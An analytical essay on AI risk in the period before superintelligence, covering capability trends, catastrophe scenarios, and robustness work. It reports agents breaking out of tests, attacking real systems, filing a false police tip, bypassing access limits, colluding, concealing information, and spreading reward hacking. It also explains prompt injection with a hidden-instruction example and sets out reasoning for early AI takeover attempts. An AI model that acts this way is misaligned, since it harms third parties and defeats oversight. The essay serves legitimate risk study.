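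Companies want agents that can keep pursuing a goal, and METR has found that the length of tasks agents can finish is growing quickly. Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that people should start to worry if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. The two already rise together on several measures, including the preference tests and the re-analysis by Graham and colleagues.

Better memory and steadier attention would prevent many accidents, but they would also help an agent pursue a bad goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that the risk from deception is currently limited because agents can't pursue goals steadily over long periods. People who fund work to make agents more reliable should therefore also want evidence about which goals those agents have learned.

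## How long will AI stay uneven and short of superintelligence?

The period between the first AI that can do serious damage and the first superintelligence could last two years or several decades. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one is about 2 percent over two years and 18 percent over twenty. But twenty years would also give people longer to learn from smaller failures. In the two-stage model, a longer middle period would raise the risk of a disaster before superintelligence and might lower the risk of one caused by superintelligence.

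The length of the mid-capability period also affects which projects are worth starting. A three-year project that helps only with mid-capability systems would be useful for 17 years if the period lasted 20 years, but it would finish too late to help if the period lasted two.

AI could still be uneven when this period ends. A system might plan better than every government and still make mistakes counting everyday objects. So it matters a great deal whether the system's remaining weaknesses are in skills it would need to take over.

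### Where models still fail

Even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* sometimes failed questions that people find easy, such as counting certain coffee mugs in a picture.

Poor vision would seriously handicap robots repairing a chip factory, but it would be less of a handicap for an AI that plans, persuades and hacks mostly through text. So visual mistakes are better evidence that AI can't yet run an economy alone than that it can't outplan people.

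AI performance on technical work is uneven too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Greater consistency would help only with the tasks it sometimes got right.

### The time horizon

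METR defines an AI's time horizon as how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. METR gives AI agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, measures how long skilled people take on many of the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon after t months would be

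27 hours × 2^(t / 3.6)

That is about tenfold growth a year. At that rate, the horizon would reach 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) in late 2027 and pass 2,000 hours (roughly a working year) after about 22 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). At that slower pace, reaching a working year would take more than three and a half years.

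The starting figure is quite uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, an error that large in the horizons would move the date of any milestone by only about four months, so the doubling time matters much more. The doubling time could also change if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it had.

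Some tenfold increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may be easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking people 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so it doesn't explain the growth since then.

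There are other reasons to doubt that the trend will continue. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies have also been devoting a growing share of their computing power to this training, and that share can't keep multiplying. But progress could speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

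### Real work

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that time horizons, the lengths of task an AI can complete, probably differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on the trend were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the real lengths at about 16 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively.

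If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts. If that continued, the middle period could last far longer.

The 80 percent standard may exaggerate the gap, because some tasks that employees assign are probably impossible or badly described. If a quarter were, no AI could reach 80 percent. The gap looks smaller with a 50 percent standard. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of the research tasks they are given that would take people two to four hours. This suggests a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, which is about a tenth of METR's highest figure and so roughly a year behind it. The true gap may be larger, since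 researchers probably don't delegate tasks they expect the agents to fail.

### Strategy and judgement

Reinforcement learning is harder to use when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer was good, as with choosing a research direction. AI systems' judgement might therefore lag behind their technical skill. METR's November report included some tests of this.

In one test, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR had too few tests of this kind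 to show how quickly judgement is improving.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

So there is some evidence that judgement lags, but it bears only indirectly on strategy. The evaluations don't include opponents who change their plans in response, as people would if an AI tried to take over. The lag may also do little to lengthen the middle period if people supply the judgement while AI does the rest of the research.

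### AI speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence for a short middle period is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

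Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work if METR is right. Computing power also contributes to progress, so better methods would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. In a simple model where labour and experiments contribute equally to finding better methods, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

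The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment on METR's findings, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason before answering. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time boost later, in which case there is less reason to expect the acceleration to compound. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, but because of the redactions, others can't tell whether that evidence rules out this explanation.

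OpenAI's pretraining results raise a similar problem. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

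This could mean that AI is finding better training methods. But *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated improvements at once. A catch-up like that wouldn't continue at the same rate.

Loss has also been a poor guide to overall ability. It leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The recent break in the loss trend doesn't appear in two broader capability indexes, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they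 gain from writing longer outputs. The loss data are therefore a reason to take rapid progress seriously, but a weak basis for predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

### Forecasts and their record

Recent progress has surprised even forecasters who expected AI to advance quickly, but they can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, though it came from a harder set of tasks.

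The AI Futures Project now expects advanced AI much sooner than it did before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The group now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the acceleration they now infer from METR's report had less than a 4 percent chance of happening. That report was the biggest reason for the change, so if nostalgebraist is right about what caused the apparent acceleration, much of the case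 for such early dates disappears.

A middle period of only a few years now seems quite plausible, and planning only for a much longer one would be reckless. But the evidence that it will last just one or two years depends heavily on redacted data from one company, and data from real work suggest it will last longer.

### What each duration would imply

If superintelligence is about two years away, people who put mid-capability systems first can justify only quick measures, such as limiting the permissions of agents already in use. Slow theoretical research on aligning superintelligence would also finish too late. A short timeline strengthens the case for slowing development more than it does for any other work favoured by people who put superintelligence first. For those who would divide the effort, it becomes more urgent to improve the alignment research done by AI.

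If AI stays uneven and short of superintelligence for five to ten years, three-year projects could help make both mid-capability systems and superintelligence safer. Researchers could study failures in several generations of AI and apply what they learned to the next. Dividing effort between the two probably makes the most sense on this timeline, provided that the lessons carry over.

If AI stays uneven and short of superintelligence for twenty years or more, more new safety funding should go to mid-capability systems, because accidents would have longer to accumulate and better safeguards would stay useful. Alignment theorists would also have more time to solve a hard problem. They could reasonably argue that they might need all twenty years, but they would run more risk of preparing for a kind of AI that nobody ends up building.

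A funder can weigh these possibilities together instead of choosing one. The three-year project would finish too late if the period lasts two years, but would be useful for 17 years if it lasts twenty. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should therefore expect 8.5 useful years on average. Quick measures would help in either case, so they should usually come first, but an even chance of a short period isn't enough to rule out slower work.

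## Could systems short of superintelligence cause an irrecoverable disaster?

In the two-stage model, which systems to prioritize depends partly on how often humanity would recover from a disaster caused by a mid-capability system. If it often wouldn't, these systems could cause a disaster as bad as one caused by superintelligence, and sooner.

### The argument

The case for taking an early irrecoverable disaster seriously has four steps:

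1. Destroying an industrial economy takes fewer abilities than running one.
2. AI improves unevenly, so some systems will probably have the destructive abilities before any system can run an economy.
3. An AI that depends on people has a reason not to harm them, but a myopic AI ignores that reason.
4. Disaster could therefore come before there is any AI that could survive it.

The third step applies to more than myopic systems. Dependence on people deters an AI only if it cares about its future and foresees what its actions will do. An agent that loses track of its task may let a reactor melt down even if it badly needs the electricity. An AI's dependence on people also doesn't deter a terrorist who is using it.

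The argument makes an early disaster plausible, but it still doesn't establish that the disaster would be irrecoverable. A disaster that wrecks an economy could leave billions of people alive to rebuild it.

### Where the idea comes from

Turchin and Denkenberger match kinds of disaster to three levels of AI. Narrow AI, which works well in one field, might cause an accident in critical infrastructure. Young AI, which has slightly more general ability than people and has begun to improve itself, might start a war to protect itself. Mature AI has taken over the world. They think methods for controlling superintelligence probably wouldn't work on narrow AI, which depends mainly on people. If so, work on superintelligence won't automatically make earlier systems safe.

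Their young AI is dangerous partly because it has to act before rival AIs are built. They guess that about 100 teams will build human-level AI within two years of one another, so the typical gap between one team and the next would be about seven days. With a rival only a week behind, the AI couldn't wait for a better plan and might cause a global catastrophe, for example by provoking a nuclear war, to stop other teams from finishing. In this respect it is deadlier than a more capable AI, which could probably use better technology to take over without killing anyone.

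The seven-day gap is two years divided by 100, which is a guess at the number of serious competitors. With five, the typical gap would be nearly five months, and the hurry would be much less extreme. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect the danger to peak after AI begins to improve itself but before it achieves global power. That is a later stage than the one many people have in mind when they argue for putting mid-capability systems first, where agents are still clumsy.

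In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe if it had the "crucial capabilities" for one, such as skill at manipulating people, even if it were mediocre at everything else. He argues that these capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. He calls the risks "disjunctive" because any one of several separate routes would be enough for disaster.

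Sotala's 2018 blog post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* explains why even an AI that plans ahead might try to take over before it is likely to succeed. To use invented numbers, suppose it has a 5 percent chance of success now. If it waits, a rival AI is 95 percent likely to move first and stop it, and its chance of success is 50 percent if no rival does. Waiting therefore gives it only a 2.5 percent chance overall, so it does better to act now, although it will almost certainly fail. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people, so the argument for early disaster doesn't depend on the AI being short-sighted.

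Sotala counts a disaster as catastrophic if it kills at least ten million people. That is about one in every 800 people worldwide, so a disaster could far exceed this threshold and still be recoverable.

### Why the damage might limit itself

The main objection is that killing or permanently disempowering everyone would take a long time, and people would respond by disconnecting machines, closing borders, changing passwords and moving away. Even the pathogen in Vermeer's example leaves survivors, and an AI trying to kill everyone would have to find them, perhaps over many years. A system that loses track of its task is badly suited to this. Turchin and Denkenberger accept a version of this objection for computer viruses that use narrow AI. If such viruses appear gradually, antivirus companies can prepare, and people can turn off the most vulnerable systems. A virus that affected only one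 kind of target, such as cars or home electronics, wouldn't cause extinction.

The damage may also stop AI development. A commenter under Kendiukhov's essay argued that a disaster that shuts down chip factories would end most of it while leaving people alive.

An AI that destroys the infrastructure it runs on will eventually stop working, but how well this protects people depends on what it destroys. Without electricity, a data center stops once its backup fuel runs out, usually within days. Without chip factories, it could keep running for years, until its chips wore out. This limit works best against harm that requires the AI to keep acting. It doesn't prevent harm that takes only one action, such as launching a missile or releasing a pathogen, because that harm can continue after the AI stops.

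The forum post *The Agentic Clusterfuck* describes a continuing disaster that begins with an openly available agent that can earn enough online to pay for its own computing power. People start huge numbers of these agents, some for scams. Nobody can recall them all, because they can copy themselves to any computer that can run them. The post puts the chance of something vaguely like this happening within a few years at roughly 35 percent. The agents would not need a common plan, but they would need to be reliable enough to keep covering their computing costs.

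Commenters doubt that independent agents could support themselves, because a company with cheap computing power can start its own agent for less than an independent one needs to earn, and many competitors would reduce everyone's profits. Another commenter replies that legitimate businesses wouldn't use up the opportunities for crime. Even so, the agents need a working internet to make money. If they made it unusable, which is the concern raised in the post, many would go broke. That would be a very expensive disaster, but people could recover from it.

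### Cascades, war and a worse starting point

One reply to the objection that such disasters would be self-limiting is that damage can spread after the AI has stopped. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that power, transport and food production used to work without computers but increasingly depend on them. Turning the computers off could then leave people without food, heating or medicine. Dams, nuclear power stations and stores of spent nuclear fuel also become dangerous without constant maintenance.

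Such a collapse could kill an enormous number of people. It seems less likely to kill everyone, since hundreds of millions already live without electricity and many farm with little machinery. The most automated places would be hit hardest, and less affected places could send help.

War is more worrying, because people have already built the weapons. An AI could cause one by giving a convincing false warning or bad advice during a crisis, without having to run a long campaign. Governments have only minutes to decide whether to respond to a nuclear attack. Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer errors have been a main cause of past near misses, and that human intervention prevented war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, but an AI system in his place might have treated the warning as real.

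Experts disagree about whether humanity could recover from a full nuclear war. Much of the danger comes from the arsenals and would remain even if AI were perfectly reliable. Still, triggering a nuclear war seems the clearest way for a fairly weak system to cause an irrecoverable disaster, because the system would need to make only one mistake and people would then carry out the war.

Humanity might also recover from a catastrophe but be less able to handle later risks. Sotala suggests that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that a later AI project fails even more badly. To use invented numbers, if there is a 10 percent chance of an early catastrophe and 3 percent of such catastrophes are irrecoverable, the direct risk of an irrecoverable disaster is 0.3 percent. But if survivors also face a 25 percent risk from superintelligence instead of 20 percent,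 that adds about 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the direct risk. In this example, an early catastrophe threatens humanity's permanent future mainly by leaving people less able to handle the next one.

A disaster could also be irrecoverable without killing many people. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a government that uses narrow AI to watch everyone and unify the world by force, perhaps promising to prevent other dangers. If its rule never ended, most of humanity would never regain control of its future. But Turchin and Denkenberger think such a society would be fragile, and its collapse might give people another chance.

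### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is the best-known account of how small faults cascade. Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled if each event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and no good place to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads to the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will have serious accidents now and then however careful people are.

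Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves closed on the backup pipes after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators believed it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. None of these faults would have been disastrous alone, and the operators couldn't see how they had combined.

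Adding safety devices may not solve this problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also thought that complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central rules, and that one organization can't easily provide both. Other researchers, including Todd La Porte at Berkeley, replied that aircraft carriers and air-traffic control do provide both and have few serious accidents.

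AI agents could make more of the economy resemble a nuclear power station, where failures can spread quickly and in unexpected ways. They act faster than people can follow and sometimes find routes between systems that nobody intended. Many organizations use copies of the same model, so one weakness could appear in thousands of places at once.

Turchin and Denkenberger are more hopeful about accidents. They agree that accidents usually combine errors at several levels, but say that most have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate on it. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, for example, they thought the priority should be improving how well the car recognized pedestrians. If Perrow is right, fixing the main cause of the last accident may do little to prevent the next one, because the next one will combine different faults.

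Perrow's theory explains why accidents happen, but it gives little reason to expect an irrecoverable one. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor but released little radiation. An accident could threaten everyone only if the systems involved were linked across the world or the same fault struck nearly everywhere at once.

### What AI agents have done so far

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described things Claude had done on real websites when it shouldn't have. They included submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

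In one case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and perform them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic describes most of the behaviors in its report as "persistence", meaning Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

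The more serious incidents came to light over the summer. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July broke out of a cybersecurity test. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth notes that the same behavior in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that some of its models had broken into real systems during testing. According to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

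Anthropic later investigated its incidents and found two recurring faults. The model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue (biased reasoning), and it was willing to do harm to finish the task (recklessness). The researchers were most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When they reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model still continued the attack unless the evidence was unambiguous.

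These incidents resemble Perrow's accidents in that several things had to go wrong together: the environment was misconfigured, the model's reasoning favored convenient conclusions, and the usual safeguards were off. But the runs weren't tightly coupled. They took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so people had plenty of time to intervene but didn't because nobody had noticed what was happening.

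How often such incidents happen depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents of this severity, though most of those transcripts probably involved no chance to attack a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

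Most of this looks more like poor judgment than a plan against people. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents, no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, did collude. The company disclosed that some systems had also concealed information during tests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI discloses AI models tried to evade restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's account of the July attack, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses reward hacking and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop. Coordinating to get a better test score is far from trying to take over the world, but it shows that several agents can go wrong together.

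### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of joint failure in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one faulty test would reject correct code. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

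In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record showed only honest work. At those rates, a team of 16 would be expected to produce fewer than one cheat while the record was honest, but about 14 of the other 15 agents would cheat after seeing one accepted cheat.

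Catching the cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though nearly all of them saw it labeled as rejected. The record showed them a method that passed the test, as well as what the team would tolerate.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12 percent after three rounds when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

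Some results were more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, though, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't seen one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it isn't clear how often cheating would start to spread this way in a real company.

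The experiments are good evidence that agents' failures can be correlated. That matters for cascades, because engineers often rely on backups failing at different times. An organization that uses a thousand agents to run a power grid shouldn't assume that 960 will behave well just because 96 percent of them did when tested alone.

The incidents so far make it more plausible that an early disaster could begin, but they are still very weak evidence that it would be irrecoverable. Their harms include a spam message, break-ins that companies could contain, and code that passed a test it should have failed. For a failure to cause even Sotala's ten million deaths, agents would need control of dangerous equipment, the failure would have to spread faster than people could respond, and there would have to be no working backup. To be irrecoverable, it would also have to prevent the survivors from rebuilding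 or start something much worse, such as a nuclear war.

### Whether small disasters work as warnings

Small incidents could reduce the danger if people learn from them, and the responses to incidents in 2026 give some support to this hope. After incidents at the company, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new system that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run and alerts a person. In October Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its containment.

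The models seem to have improved too. In a simulated version of one incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Even 30 percent is alarming. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly saying that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

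Kendiukhov predicted that institutions would ignore or play down early warnings. So far the companies have done better than that by investigating these incidents, publishing their findings and changing their practices. But they were slow to notice the incidents. One of Anthropic's happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. The model submitted the false police tip on July 18, and the police learned of it eleven weeks later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Warnings this late would be of little use if the next failure took only an hour.

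Companies can also misjudge an incident at first. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had said it thought its targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and that the company should have been more careful about trusting Claude's account of its beliefs. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught the incident.

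Warnings are most useful for accidents that resemble earlier, smaller ones, but companies already have good reasons to prevent such accidents. Charitable money may therefore do more good where a warning is less likely or where the people who receive it can't fix the problem. This includes the use of AI in nuclear warning systems, where there may be no smaller accident first, and failures that spread across many organizations, each of which may see only its own part.

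## Robustness and reliability work

Robustness work could prevent many of the accidents that worry people who put mid-capability systems first. Reliability research, which is meant to make AI systems fail less often on ordinary inputs, could prevent them too. It is less clear whether either would help with superintelligence, because making an AI more dependable usually makes it more capable too.

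### Hostile inputs

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a skill file. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize their unread messages, and one message contains an order, in white text on a white background, to forward their bank statements to a stranger. A person wouldn't see the order, but the agent may obey it. A language model receives the user's request and the message as one stream of text, and has to work out from context which parts are instructions.

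Developers defend models against attacks partly through adversarial training. They write many attacks, or have another AI write them, and reward the model for ignoring them. Then they look for attacks that still work and train on those too. The model gets better at resisting attacks that resemble the ones it has seen, so attackers look for different ones.

Developers also use filters, separate programs that inspect a model's inputs or outputs. Filters are hard to tune because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 documents contains an injection, and a filter catches 99 percent of injections but also blocks 1 percent of harmless documents. Out of a million documents, it will block 99 of the 100 injections and about 10,000 harmless documents. A company that finds this too disruptive will make the filter less sensitive and let more attacks through.

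Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much an attack's success depends on the setting. In a coding environment, no attack worked, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without the extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which may do better.

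If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded 86 percent of the time. So some situations must have been easy to attack, while others withstood all 200 attempts. An average success rate therefore understates the danger from a patient attacker, who can look for the easy situations.

### Changed conditions

A model can also fail when nobody is attacking it. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind with Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Gemini 3.1 Pro normally passed 67.4 percent of the tasks. When the researchers added plausible but wrong advice from the user, it passed only 36.0 percent. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

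The original test would have missed this weakness because it doesn't include bad advice. People at work are often wrong about how to do the jobs they hand over, so the changed version may be more realistic.

Testing also takes more work as the acceptable error rate falls. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 steps, testers have to observe about 30,000 steps without a mistake. Those steps have to resemble the ones the agent will face in use, and a new version of the model may need the whole test again.

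### Long tasks and voting

One mistake in 10,000 steps may sound needlessly strict, but long tasks require it. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is

rⁿ

An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step will finish 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. To do so 99 percent of the time, it needs to be about 99.99 percent reliable at each step, which means making a hundredth as many mistakes.

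An agent can become more reliable by correcting its own mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm, it will finish its task about 90 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent, it has to catch 99 out of 100.

Redundancy is another way to reduce errors. Suppose three copies of an agent each decide what to do at every step, and the majority wins. If each copy is wrong with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

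3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 1 percent, this comes to about 0.03 percent. If the copies always make the same mistakes, the vote doesn't help at all. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. The middle case in this table assumes that a tenth of each copy's mistakes are ones that all three make together:

| | Error per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1% | 37% |
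| Three copies, independent mistakes | 0.03% | 97% |
| Three copies, a tenth of mistakes shared | 0.12% | 88% |
| Three copies, identical mistakes | 1% | 37% |

In the third row, the shared mistakes cause about four fifths of the remaining errors, and adding more copies would do little to reduce them. Hägele and colleagues found the same limit when they averaged many answers from one model. One advantage of voting over repeating a task and averaging the results is that the copies can vote on an action before any of them takes it.

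Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to whole safety techniques. They check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a company's unwillingness to pay for safety, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share weaknesses.

They therefore suggest that research should often favor a technique that fails in different circumstances, even if it fails more often. Suppose a company's current safeguard misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. Adding a second safeguard that misses 5 percent, all of which the first also misses, would reduce the total missed to 5 percent. Adding one that misses 20 percent, but independently of the first, would reduce the total to 2 percent.

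### Proving that software works

Testers can try only some of the inputs a program might receive. A 64-megabyte file has more than 500 million bits, so nobody could try every possible file. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input. It has usually been too slow for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

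AI is well suited to writing proofs because a wrong proof does little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model can fail many times as long as it eventually gets the proof right. Wentworth's worry about slop doesn't apply here, because a proof checker won't accept an argument just because it looks sound.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic and a company called Theorem started from the tests that fuzzers already run on these libraries. Software turned each test into a precise mathematical statement, and Claude then had to prove that no data could make the program crash.

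The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One bug, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

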